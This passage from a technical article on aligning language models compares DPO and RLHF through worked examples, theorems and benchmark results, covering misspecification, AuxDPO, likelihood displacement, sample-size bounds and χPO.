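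g is the gradient of expected reward at the reference policy, and F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the policy changes as each parameter moves. In the example, g = −1/3 and F = 2/3, so the formula gives θ = −0.5/β. At β = 10 this is −0.050, close to the exact optimum of −0.053, but at β = 1 it is −0.5, half the exact optimum.

How often pair counts cause trouble in practice depends largely on how the developer collects the comparisons. Sampling both responses from π_ref removes much of the problem, at least for small changes. Each pair then appears in proportion to π_ref(y|x)·π_ref(y′|x). When the reward differences are also small, the sigmoid is almost a straight line and the projection becomes a least-squares fit, whose solution is exactly the RLHF formula above. In the example, sampling from the uniform starting policy produces equal counts, and with rewards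 a tenth as large, DPO and RLHF both choose θ = −0.05/β.

UltraFeedback, whose responses come from other models, does not meet this condition. Equal counts are not always a safeguard either. Suppose training starts at θ = 2, where response 1 has 87% of the probability. With equal counts and β = 1, DPO lowers θ to 1.57. Most of the probability that response 1 loses goes to response 3, and the expected reward falls from 0.90 to 0.87.

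How often each pair is compared can matter even when the model is a table, if people's choices do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. If people usually prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of rewards fits all three preferences. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses DPO with arbitrary win rates and general sampling strategies. It proves that the optimum is unique but finds that it generally has no closed form, unlike the optimum in DPO's derivation.

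A bigger difference between the example and real fine-tuning is the number of parameters relative to comparisons. The example has one parameter and three pairs to fit, while Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion parameters and the full UltraFeedback dataset has about 340,000 comparisons. A network with far more parameters than comparisons can probably fit almost every label, so the weights in the projection would hardly matter on the training data. The theorem about unlimited data still applies, because the network is too small to represent every possible reward over all prompts and responses. But with a finite dataset, many parameter settings fit equally well, and the projection formula does not determine which one training will reach.

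Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO and RLHF can differ for a reason unrelated to model size. Equivalence requires the optimal RLHF policy to give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. This condition fails when the reference policy strongly favours the rejected response. Suppose the rejected response is 100 times as likely as the preferred one under π_ref, the preferred response's reward is higher by 1, and β = 1. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by e, so the rejected response is still about 37 times as likely.

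This is a limitation of the KL-penalised objective, so it applies to both RLHF and DPO. The derivation of DPO uses only the change in log-odds relative to π_ref, which equals the reward difference divided by β whichever response ends up more likely. With a table and unlimited Bradley-Terry data, DPO therefore reaches the same 37-to-1 policy. Yang and colleagues themselves note that RLHF also produces a policy that favours the rejected response in this case.

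### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' repair relies on the fact that many reward functions lead RLHF to the same policy. In the local formula, the reward affects θ only through the gradient g. In the three-response example, g depends only on the difference between the rewards of responses 1 and 2, so adding the same number c to both leaves the RLHF policy unchanged.

AuxDPO adds such numbers to the implicit reward and fits them together with θ. The three differences then become 2βθ, βθ + c and −βθ + c. Setting βθ = −0.5 and c = 1.5 gives exactly the true differences of −1, 1 and 2. Because the fit is exact, the pair counts no longer affect the result. Gopalan and colleagues obtained θ = −0.5 and an expected reward of 1.20 with both sets of counts. Two existing variants of DPO did not fix the unbalanced case. IPO, which uses a different loss, and DPOP, which penalises falls in the probability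 of preferred responses, each reached θ = 0.10 and an expected reward of 0.97.

AuxDPO reaches the policy given by the local formula. At β = 1, the exact RLHF policy has an expected reward of 1.42, so AuxDPO recovers about half of the possible improvement. The theorem guarantees a match only when β is large.

For a language model, AuxDPO gives each comparison two extra numbers, δ_w for the preferred response and δ_l for the rejected one. The loss for that comparison is

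−log σ(r_θ(x,y_w) − r_θ(x,y_l) + δ_w − δ_l),

where r_θ is the implicit reward. Left unrestricted, the δs could explain every label by themselves, and the model would have no reason to change. A penalty therefore pushes them towards values that leave g unchanged, which means that the average of δ·∇log π_ref over the data must be zero.

This constraint is far more restrictive in a large model than in the example. A batch of four comparisons has eight δs and eight gradient vectors of about 8 billion entries each. Unless the vectors are linearly dependent, the constraint holds exactly only when every δ is zero, which turns AuxDPO back into DPO. Gopalan and colleagues enforce the constraint only approximately, one batch at a time, and add a small term that keeps the δs away from zero. The algorithm they tested on large models therefore has a looser constraint than the one in their theorem.

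They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B with two benchmarks. RewardBench 2 has about 1,870 prompts with preferred and rejected responses. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 exam questions with ten options each, which they converted into preference pairs by pairing the correct answer with a wrong one. For the in-domain tests, they trained the models on 80% of a benchmark and tested them on the rest. For the transfer tests, they trained the models on UltraFeedback. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy from the starting model.

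| Model | Benchmark | In-domain, DPO | In-domain, AuxDPO | Transfer, DPO | Transfer, AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Pro | 57.1 | 63.3 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench 2 | 56.0 | 66.7 | 14.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MMLU-Pro | 39.6 | 45.8 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | RewardBench 2 | 77.2 | 86.4 | 14.1 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | MMLU-Pro | 53.1 | 61.8 | 11.3 | 22.2 |
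| Qwen3 0.6B | RewardBench 2 | 55.1 | 65.3 | −8.2 | 18.4 |

AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons, with the largest gains in the RewardBench 2 transfer tests. IPO beat AuxDPO in at least one case, improving Llama 3.2 1B by 14.6% in the MMLU-Pro transfer test.

Accuracy here means the model assigns a higher score to the preferred response than to the rejected one. This is close to what DPO trains directly, and it tests whether the ranking carries over to new pairs. It does not show what the model writes when prompted, since both responses could become very unlikely while their ranking stayed correct.

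A separate test did score generated answers, using Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro questions. The starting model got 25.4% right. Training on UltraFeedback raised this to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO, while in-domain training raised it to 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. With UltraFeedback training, DPO lowered the score in five of the ten subjects that Gopalan and colleagues list, including history and law, while AuxDPO raised it in all ten. In chemistry, AuxDPO raised the score from 10.4%, about the level of guessing, to 26.8%. UltraFeedback is a general instruction dataset, so part of this gain may come from better use of the answer format.

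These results favour AuxDPO as a training method, but they do not establish why it works. None of the language-model tests include two-stage RLHF, whose policy AuxDPO is supposed to recover. The best evidence for the misspecification explanation comes from runs that trained only the last layer or a small set of added weights. AuxDPO had a clear advantage in these runs, where a lack of capacity should hurt DPO most.

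Results for other variants also call for some caution. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites a comparison of 20 DPO variants, none of which beat plain DPO after a statistical correction for multiple comparisons.

### When preferred responses become less likely

In the three-response example, the best response loses probability while a worse one gains it. A different failure can occur even when the gap between the preferred and rejected responses widens as intended. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this failure likelihood displacement, in which the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls along with the DPO loss. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap, which also widens when the rejected response's log-probability falls faster than the preferred one's.

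Razin and colleagues showed that DPO can lower the probability of the preferred answer even when each run uses a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as little as 0.03, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. In OLMo 1B, a smaller model, training to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and much of the probability went to "Yes".

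This happens because of how a language model scores words. For each prompt, the network computes a vector h, and a word's score is the inner product of h with that word's vector. To widen the gap between "No" and "Never", training moves h in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Suppose the word vectors are identical except for one coordinate that measures agreement, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. The difference between "No" and "Never" is then +1, so training moves h towards "Yes". If "No" starts with a probability of 0.85, "Yes" with 0.10 and "Never" with 0.05, moving h by one unit changes these to 0.53 for "No", 0.46 for "Yes" and 0.01 for "Never". A second unit leaves "No" at 0.13 and "Yes" at 0.86. The loss keeps falling because the odds of "No" over "Never" rise throughout, from 17 to 126.

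In a tabular model, by contrast, the same comparison raises the score of "No", lowers the score of "Never" by the same amount, and leaves the score of "Yes" unchanged, so the probability of "No" must increase.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure called the CHES score. It adds up the network's internal vectors over the words of each response, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the preferred response's sum. A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly. They trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback comparisons with different scores. Training on groups with higher scores always reduced the probability of the preferred responses more, while training on the groups with the lowest scores increased it. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, a measure proposed earlier,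 did not predict the effect.

In safety training, this can make a model refuse unsafe prompts less often. Razin and colleagues had Llama 3 8B Instruct generate two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts, then trained it with DPO to prefer refusals. On over 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals, so the two responses in most pairs were very similar. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and for Gemma 2B IT it fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Both responses came from the model being trained, so sampling from the reference policy does not prevent this failure, though it helps with the projection.

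### Training dynamics and the choice of optimum

Gopalan and colleagues locate the minimum of the DPO loss without assuming anything about how training reaches it, so better optimisation cannot fix the three-response example. Razin and colleagues instead track how gradient descent shifts probability at each step, so a different path through training could avoid likelihood displacement.

Pipano and colleagues show that the distinction between the two is less clear on a finite dataset. If each prompt has one pair of responses, halving the probability of both leaves the DPO loss unchanged, so the loss has many minimisers, some of which involve displacement. They also prove that the same loss can be derived from a weaker version of the RLHF objective, whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has an estimated reward at least as high as those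 in it, every optimum of the weaker objective cuts the probabilities of the dataset responses to at most 1/e (about 37%) of their original values. The loss therefore allows displacement, and training determines how much occurs.

In their experiments, which made four passes over a dataset of Reddit summaries, 99.63% of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in each of the next three. DPO's win rate against the starting model fell from 51.8% after one pass to 34.7% after four. Their alternative, SquaredPO, replaces the KL divergence with one whose penalty is smallest when a response keeps its original probability. They prove that this property is necessary for preventing displacement, but not that it is sufficient. SquaredPO's win rate stayed near 51%, although preferred responses still lost some probability.

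*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of the fall in preferred responses' probability to a few outlier tokens whose probability collapses, and reduces the fall with a regularisation term. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) derives a testable condition under which training can make the rejected response less likely without doing the same to the preferred one. *ACPO* (2026) reports a milder pattern in models that process both images and text. Under DPO, the implicit reward of preferred responses rose at first and then declined to about +2, while that of rejected responses fell to −25. Implicit rewards start at zero, so the preferred responses were still more likely than before training, and this would not count as displacement by Razin and colleagues' definition.

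Developers can also change the data or add a term to the loss. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of comparisons with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, and the refusal rate rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but when they kept more, the refusal rate dropped again. Adding a supervised term that directly rewards the preferred responses also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less than filtering did. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* finds that such a term largely suppresses the decline in its own experiments.

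## Does RLHF or DPO do better when the models are limited?

The equivalence of RLHF and DPO assumes that both the reward and the policy are realizable. Shi and colleagues drop these assumptions separately and then together, and compare the methods on the KL-penalised objective J_β. Neither method does better overall. RLHF does at least as well when only the policy is limited, and DPO does at least as well when only the reward model is.

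### The four cases in one example

Most of their proofs use the same three-response construction, which can be pictured as a short, a medium and a long answer to a question. People like the short and long answers equally, with a reward of 1, and the medium answer has a reward of 0. The reference policy gives each answer a probability of one third, and β = 0.1. A limited model scores answers by length alone, so the medium answer's score is always halfway between the other two. An unlimited model can give each answer any score. The table shows the value of J_β that each method reaches with unlimited data.

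| Reward model | Policy | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Unlimited | Limited | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Limited | Unlimited | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Limited | Limited | 0.67 | 0.67 |

In the first row, both methods split nearly all the probability between short and long answers.

A limited policy cannot rank both the short and the long answer above the medium one. RLHF still learns the reward exactly and then looks for the best available policy, which almost always gives a short answer (or almost always a long one). Its expected reward is close to 1, before a KL penalty of 0.11. DPO stays at the reference policy. When labellers compare short with long, they prefer each equally often, so any lean towards one conflicts with those labels. As a projection, DPO finds the available policy that best fits the preferences, but here even that policy fits them badly. RLHF loses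 its advantage if the reward gap is below 3β, because the penalty then keeps it at the reference policy too.

When the reward model is limited instead, DPO does better than RLHF. Here the reward can depend only on length, and the best fit is a constant, so the second stage of RLHF has nothing to maximise. DPO with an unlimited policy matches every win rate and finds the optimum.

Shi and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO always return equally good policies when both models have the same limits, because the models then make the same error. If the limits differ, either method can do better, and a better fit to the preferences does not guarantee a better policy. In one of their examples, the only available reward wrongly ranks the long answer below the medium one. It fits the labels worse than a constant reward does, yet RLHF scores 0.73 with it and DPO scores 0.67. In another, RLHF has the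 richer reward class but does worse by about 0.000005. These examples are existence proofs, so they provide little evidence about the size of the gap in practice.

### Where online DPO helps

Online DPO collects new comparisons during training, using responses drawn from the current policy. This helps when a limited model cannot fit all the comparisons at once. Suppose the rewards are 24 for short answers, 12 for long and 0 for medium, with β = 1, and both models can score answers only by length. Shi and colleagues also cap the difference between the short and long scores at 4. RLHF and ordinary DPO both stop at 59% short, 13% long and 28% medium, for an expected reward of 15.8. They stop there because favouring short answers also ranks medium above long, and a third of the comparisons contradict that ranking. Under online DPO, long answers become rare as training proceeds, so comparisons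 between long and medium answers become rare too. The policy reaches 87% short answers and an expected reward of 21.0.

Part of this advantage comes from the extra labels. Online DPO uses new labels on the responses it generates, while RLHF in this comparison uses a reward model fitted once to the original data. A developer using RLHF could also update the reward model with new labels.

If only the policy is limited, online DPO may not help. Suppose short and long answers have a reward of 12 and medium ones 0, with the same cap and β = 1. The best policy has an expected reward of 10.6, but DPO stays at the reference policy, which has an expected reward of 8. Online DPO stays there too, even with PILAF, a sampling rule designed to make its training steps follow J_β. Short and long answers beat medium ones almost every time, but because a win rate cannot exceed 100%, the labels from these comparisons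 are too weak to outweigh the even split between short and long.

The result does not hold for every limited policy. In the earlier example, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and β = 0.1, sampling from the current policy makes the even split unstable. Any small lean towards short answers grows until online DPO gets close to the RLHF policy.

### What a DPO policy has to represent

Which case describes real training? OpenAI's InstructGPT used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and a policy with 175 billion, which suggests that the reward model is the weaker part. Shi and colleagues argue that the policy also has a harder job, because a language model writes one token at a time. At each step it has to favour tokens that lead to good responses later. They build on *From r to Q* (2024) and write the optimal policy as

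π*(y_t | x, y_<t) ∝ π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)·exp(q*(y_t | x, y_<t)/β).

Here y_<t is the text before token t. If y_t ends the response, q* is simply the reward r*(x,y). Otherwise it depends on every possible next token s:

q*(y_t | x, y_<t) = β·log Σ_s π_ref(s | x, y_≤t)·exp(q*(s | x, y_≤t)/β).

Take a response of two tokens. The first is an opening, A or B, and the second either cites a source, for a reward of 2, or does not, for a reward of 0. Let β = 1, and let π_ref choose each opening half the time. After A it cites a source 90% of the time, and after B only 10%. The recursion starts from the end:

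q*(A) = log(0.9·e² + 0.1) = 1.91, and q*(B) = log(0.1·e² + 0.9) = 0.49.

The optimal policy therefore opens with A 80% of the time. A reward model only has to detect whether the response cites a source. A DPO policy has to do that and also favor A over B, although the reward does not depend on the opening. This preference arises only because π_ref cites sources at different rates after the two openings. If the rates were equal, the preference would disappear, but r* would stay the same.

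*From r to Q* proves that token-level rewards and optimal q-functions (q*) correspond one to one. But Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that converting a reward into q* is much harder than the reverse. Turning a reward into a policy requires solving a reinforcement-learning problem, while turning q* into a policy takes only an exponential and a normalisation. A method that learns q* from the labels is therefore already learning the policy.

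The final policy in RLHF also has to represent q*, or come as close as its class allows. Unlike DPO, RLHF learns it from responses the model generates in the second stage, which take computation but no new labels. Shi and colleagues conclude that a policy is more prone to misspecification than a reward model of the same size. The recursion makes this plausible, but they do not prove it for neural networks. Fine-tuning also starts from a network that already encodes π_ref, which may make q* easier to learn than one would expect from the formula.

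### How much data each method needs

The usual log-linear theory gives a whole response one feature vector. The reward and the policy then have the same best weights and take the same amount of data to learn, so the token-level difference does not appear. Shi and colleagues therefore give each token its own d features. They do not address whether linear features describe a real network.

Their example again has two tokens, a and b. The reward is

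r*(a,b) = β·[u·ψ(a) + v·ψ(a) + ψ₁(b)],

where ψ(a) is the feature vector of the first token and ψ₁(b) is one feature of the second. Only k of the d entries of u are non-zero, so u is k-sparse, while v can be dense. The term v·ψ(a) is built into the features of the second token, so the reward model gets it for free and only has to find u. In a DPO policy, the same term cancels when the probabilities of the second token are normalised. The first token's weights then have to supply it, so DPO has to find u + v, which has no zeros to exploit.

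Sparsity reduces the data needed because when most weights are known to be zero, fewer have to be estimated. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) analyses an ℓ1 penalty, which adds the sum of the absolute weights to the loss and pushes unneeded weights to zero. Shi and colleagues adapt its result and measure the average squared error in the reward differences between the compared responses. With n comparisons, this error is at most of order √(k·log d/n) for the reward model and at least of order d/n for DPO.

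Since d/n shrinks faster, the comparison favours RLHF only while n is below about d²/(k·log d). The lower bound for DPO also needs n to be at least of order d. The theorem therefore separates the methods when

d ≲ n ≲ d²/(k·log d),

and this range exists only if k·log d is smaller than d.

Yao and colleagues' experiments provide realistic values for d and k. The last layer of Llama 3.2 1B has d = 2,048 features, and their penalised reward models kept between 4% and 8% of the weights. At 5%, k = 102 and the range is from about 2,000 to 5,400 comparisons. With k = 10, the range extends to about 55,000. The table sets all constants to 1. Its last column uses a faster rate, k·log d/n, which Yao and colleagues prove holds when no small group of features is close to redundant.

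| Comparisons, n | DPO, at least | Reward model, k = 10, at most | Reward model, k = 102, at most | Reward model, k = 102, faster rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 5,000 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| 20,000 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The comparison is undecided where the reward model's figure is larger than DPO's, because the reward model's figure is an upper bound and DPO's is a lower bound. Under the faster rate, the reward model has about a 2.6-fold advantage at every n. The value of k is also uncertain. On one dataset, the share of weights that the penalised model kept rose from about 4.5% to 7.5% as the data grew from 800 to 3,200 comparisons, so the true reward may be less sparse than these fits suggest.

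The range is narrower for the quality of the final policy. Shi and colleagues show that RLHF's loss in J_β is at most of order (k·log d/n)^(1/4) and DPO's is at least of order d/n, each multiplied by a factor that depends on the data. If we ignore those factors, the range for k = 102 ends at about 2,800 comparisons.

The theorem also assumes that every feature vector has length at most a constant L, which restricts when it can separate RLHF from DPO. The lower bound for DPO needs at least order d²/L² comparisons, because a limited total variance is spread over d directions. If L stays fixed as d grows, n must be at least of order d², and √(k·log d/n) is then no longer of smaller order than d/n. If L grows like √d, there is still a range of n where √(k·log d/n) is smaller. But reward gaps can then be very large, and the constant in the reward model's bound grows exponentially with L, for the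 same reason that e^(R_max) appears in other Bradley-Terry bounds.

DPO also has the information it would need to do better. The lower bound treats v as unknown, but a learner could compute v from the features and π_ref, then penalise the distance between its weights and v. This would turn DPO's task into the same sparse problem. The separation therefore depends on the learner's built-in preference for simple solutions and on the reward model using an ℓ1 penalty, which ordinary reward training does not include. When Yao and colleagues trained the whole network instead of only the last layer, the penalty raised accuracy by just 0.9%.

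### Tests on GPT-2 Large

Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests, and used an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and a new output layer. They compared RLHF with online DPO and repeated each run with three random seeds.

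The results followed the theory. RLHF did better with a perfect reward and a weak policy, and online DPO did better with a weak reward model and a fully trained policy. When both were weak, RLHF did worse than online DPO, which Shi and colleagues attribute to an especially weak reward model. When neither was weak, RLHF's lead grew as the reward multiplier increased from 0.4 to 1 to 4. Their analysis predicts this, because online DPO's training steps drift further from J_β as rewards get larger.

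In the weak-reward runs, online DPO used labels from the true reward while RLHF used only the learned reward, so DPO won partly because its labels were better. Freezing layers makes a model weaker, but the unfrozen model may still be unable to represent the optimal policy, so the "strong" condition is strong only relative to the frozen one.

A separate test used between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, labelled for either overall quality or safety. As the data shrank, a reward model ranked held-out responses more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did. This agrees with the sample-size theorem, but Shi and colleagues describe no sparsity penalty in these runs, so the test does not show that sparsity is the reason. They say limited computing power kept their experiments small. They cite larger studies with the same pattern, including comparisons on Llama and Tulu 2 models in which RLHF beat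 DPO when it had a good reward model.

### When checking is easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO reach the same solution when the reward and policy classes match. The reward model also cannot contain more information than the comparisons that trained it. They ask why methods that generate new responses during training still usually do better.

They reproduced the gap in a controlled test with Pythia models summarising Reddit posts. They trained one version with DPO directly on the human comparisons. For the other, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model fitted to the same comparisons picked the best and worst, and they ran DPO on those pairs. Unlike Shi and colleagues' online DPO, this second version used no new human labels, but it still did clearly better with GPT-4o as judge. The gap stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points when they trained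 on smaller fractions of the data.

Both versions used the same loss and the same penalty for leaving the reference policy, so neither explains the difference. Nearly tripling the number of generated training pairs barely changed the result, so the extra samples were not the main cause. The online step still improved a DPO-trained policy when every comparison came from the starting model, which counts against the idea that reward models merely make better use of varied data. Shi and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that online DPO adds little when the policy is limited. Both readings have some support because the online step improved the DPO-trained policy but only matched ordinary DPO when it began from the starting model.

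Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that a good summary is easier to recognise than to write. RLHF can then learn a simple reward model from few comparisons, and its reinforcement learning step only has to consider policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO has to search the whole policy class. The sparse-reward theorem gives an example in which the reward u is simple and the policy u + v is complicated.

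This explanation predicts that the gap should vanish when checking a summary is as hard as writing one. Two experiments tested this. The first limited summaries to two words, and the online step added only about one percentage point. The second replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score based on word overlap with a reference summary, and the online step added nothing. A model that can compute that score has to know the reference summary, so it could write it out. Both experiments also changed other things, including the source of the labels, so they support the explanation but don't rule out others.

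### Tests on larger models

A later paper, *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025), questions part of this account by proving that DPO's implicit reward can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones even if the model can hardly ever write a correct one. The implicit reward measures only how much an answer's probability has changed from π_ref. It can therefore score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ without the total probability of correct answers rising by more than a factor of e^(δ/β). With δ = β = 1, a model that solves a problem once in a billion attempts could learn to separate correct from incorrect answers perfectly while still solving the problem fewer than three times in a billion.

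One experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. They are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. With a trained Pythia-1B model, the implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, against 98.0% for a separate reward model, even though the policy did not produce a single correct cycle. So the difficulty of generating good answers does not explain why implicit rewards often rank worse. Swamy and colleagues' claim about the quality of the trained policy can still hold, because this policy ranked answers well but failed to generate correct ones.

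Razin and colleagues attribute the worse ranking to the way DPO learns about individual tokens. In a simplified setting with one-token responses and fixed internal vectors, training on a comparison changes only the output weights of its two tokens. Tokens that never appear in the data keep their old weights, and the implicit reward ranks them no better than chance. The network then has the same weakness as a table with one row per token. A separate reward model scores the internal vector of the whole response, so it can generalize to new words with a similar meaning.

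RLHF's separate reward models can generalize to new wordings far better than DPO's implicit rewards. In one experiment, four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters were trained to prefer statements of agreement to statements of disagreement. Both kinds of reward ranked the original wording perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate reward models still scored 100%, but the implicit rewards scored about 2%, far worse than guessing. Because the probabilities of all possible responses must sum to one, making one way of agreeing more likely can make another less likely.

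On UltraFeedback, with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, separate reward models also did better than implicit rewards on ordinary held-out responses and on paraphrased or translated ones. The implicit rewards did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were new to both.

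## Which guarantees avoid counting prompts and responses?

PEPO's bound grows with |X|·|Y|² because a table has a separate entry for every prompt and response. Bounds for general policy classes instead depend on log|Π|, where |Π| is the number of policies the model can represent. For a network, this number depends only on the weights, so it does not change with response length.

### Counting policies

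A network with d weights stored as 16-bit numbers has 2^(16d) possible settings, so its policy class is finite. Each policy's implicit reward determines the probability of every possible label, and DPO selects the policy that makes the observed labels most probable. DPO can select a wrong policy by chance, and the proof gives the probability of this happening.

Let p be the win probability that a policy implies for a pair of responses, and p* the true one. The squared Hellinger distance between them is

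(√p − √p*)² + (√(1 − p) − √(1 − p*))²,

and D² is its average over the pairs in the data distribution. A policy that implies 60% wherever the truth is 73% has D² = 0.019.

For each comparison, take the ratio of the probability that the wrong policy gave to the observed label to that label's true probability. The square root of this ratio has an average of 1 − D²/2. Over n independent comparisons, the product of these square roots has an average of (1 − D²/2)^n, which is at most e^(−n·D²/2). The wrong policy fits the labels at least as well as the truth only if the product is at least 1, and by Markov's inequality the chance of that is at most the product's average. With D² = 0.019 and 1,000 labels, this upper bound is about 1 in 14,000.

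A class with many wrong policies offers many chances for one of them to fit by luck. Adding up these chances (a step called the union bound) shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the selected policy satisfies

D² ≤ 2·log(|Π|/δ)/n,

provided that some policy in the class implies exactly the true probabilities. Huang and colleagues use this lemma. The logarithm appears because each wrong policy's chance shrinks exponentially with n, so squaring the number of policies only doubles the number of labels needed.

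If the weights are real numbers, the class is infinite, so the theory uses a covering number, which is the number of functions needed so that every function in the class is within a small distance of one of them. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) sets that distance to 1/(6·(1 + e^(R_max))·n), where R_max bounds the reward and n is the number of comparisons. For a reward that is linear in 2,048 features, with feature and weight vectors of length at most 1, R_max = 1 and 60,000 comparisons, the logarithm of the covering number is about 30,000. This logarithm grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

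### From prediction error to regret

Accurate win probabilities give accurate reward differences, at the price of an exponential in R_max. Huang and colleagues show that the mean squared error E of these differences, for responses drawn from the data distribution, is at most

128·R_max²·e^(4·R_max)·log(|Π|/δ)/n.

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality turns this error into a bound on the average error for responses that a policy π favours, as in PEPO's proof. The bound is √(C_π·E), where C_π is the coverage coefficient of π.

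The regret J(π*) − J(π̂) involves this error for both π* and π̂. Without pessimism, the regret is at most of order √(C*·E) + √(C_π̂·E), and the second term again involves C_all.

If the class contains every policy, C_all is at least |Y|, because the rarest response makes up no more than 1/|Y| of the data. A network cannot represent every policy, but a bound with C_all still has to cover every odd string that some setting of the weights would produce. A guarantee therefore has to keep C_all small as well as replace |X|·|Y|² with log|Π|.

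### Why plain DPO needs all-policy coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO needs all-policy coverage in the worst case. Their counterexample has three responses, and the reference policy produces only the first two. With β = 1, lowering the optimal policy's implicit rewards for those two responses by 0.01 keeps the difference between them the same, so the DPO loss does not change. But both probabilities fall by about 1%, and the lost probability goes to the third response. Because the reference policy never produces that response, the KL penalty is infinite and J_β = −∞.

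A softmax model never gives a response zero probability, so in practice the penalty is finite. If π_ref gives the third response a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the penalty is about 2.3, which is still larger than the full range of a reward between 0 and 1. Nearly all of this loss comes from the penalty, since moving 1% of the probability can lower expected reward by at most 0.01. The result also shows only that such a policy fits the data, and gradient descent may never reach it.

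Song and colleagues also prove that all-policy coverage is enough to bound DPO's regret. If no policy makes any response more than C_glo times as likely as π_ref does, the regret is at most of order C_glo times the root-mean-square error of DPO's implicit reward.

Two-stage RLHF needs less coverage from its data. Its second stage measures the KL divergence on responses the model generates, so the penalty rises as soon as the model shifts probability to an unfamiliar response. If the reward model's outputs never exceed R′ in absolute value, the final policy's KL divergence from π_ref is at most 2R′/β, and the data has to cover only policies within that limit.

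That distance can be large. It is 40 when R′ = 1 and β = 0.05, so a policy within that distance could always give a response that π_ref would give once in 2 × 10¹⁷ attempts. Song and colleagues call their RLHF bound "never vacuous" because its coverage constant is finite, but a constant that large puts the bound far above the largest possible loss. They conjecture that single-policy coverage is not enough for RLHF with a KL penalty, because a modest KL divergence allows enormous probability ratios.

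### What the χ² term changes

An example by Huang and colleagues supports this conjecture and shows what their method, χPO, does differently. In the example, one prompt has four responses, and the learner has n comparisons sampled from π_ref. The learner considers two reward functions, one true and one false.

| Response | Probability under π_ref | True reward | False reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
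| Rare A | 1/(2n) | 1 | 0 |
| Rare B | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 |
| Useless | (n − 2)/(2n) | 0 | 0 |

With n = 1,000, about 14% of datasets contain neither rare response. Both reward functions then fit the labels equally well, and the learner may choose the false one. No method could learn from such data that Rare A is best. But a policy that always gives the safe response earns 0.5 and has a coverage coefficient of only 2, so a method with a single-policy guarantee should do almost as well as that policy.

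Suppose the learner has the false reward and β = 0.05. With a KL penalty, RLHF and DPO reach the same policy in this example, which gives Rare B 96% of the time and earns about 0.02. With the same reward and β, χPO gives the safe response 99.4% of the time and earns 0.497. A larger β helps the KL version, but even the best value, about 0.145, raises its earnings only to 0.47. In an extended example with a second prompt, Huang and colleagues prove that DPO loses at least order 1/log n for every β, while χPO loses at most order 1/√n. Increasing the number of comparisons, n, from a thousand to a million halves 1/log n and divides 1/√n by about 32.

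The change to the algorithm is one line. Where DPO has log z, with z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), χPO has z + log z. Its loss for one comparison is

−log σ(clip[β·(z_w + log z_w) − β·(z_l + log z_l)]),

where the clipping keeps the difference between −2·R_max and 2·R_max. This corresponds to an objective with two penalties, β·KL and β·(C_π − 1)/2. The second is the χ² divergence. Used alone, it can push a response's probability to exactly zero, and the substitution that removes the reward model from DPO then fails. The logarithm keeps every probability positive.

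With both penalties, the optimal policy can make a response at most about 1 + R_max/β times as likely as π_ref does, up to a constant. With KL alone, the limit is e^(R_max/β). For R_max = 1 and β = 0.05, the first limit is 21, up to that constant, and the second is about 485 million.

The proof uses the fact that χPO's policy maximises the penalised objective under its own implicit reward. The troublesome error on the responses of π̂ then comes with a penalty attached, and for any value of C_π̂,

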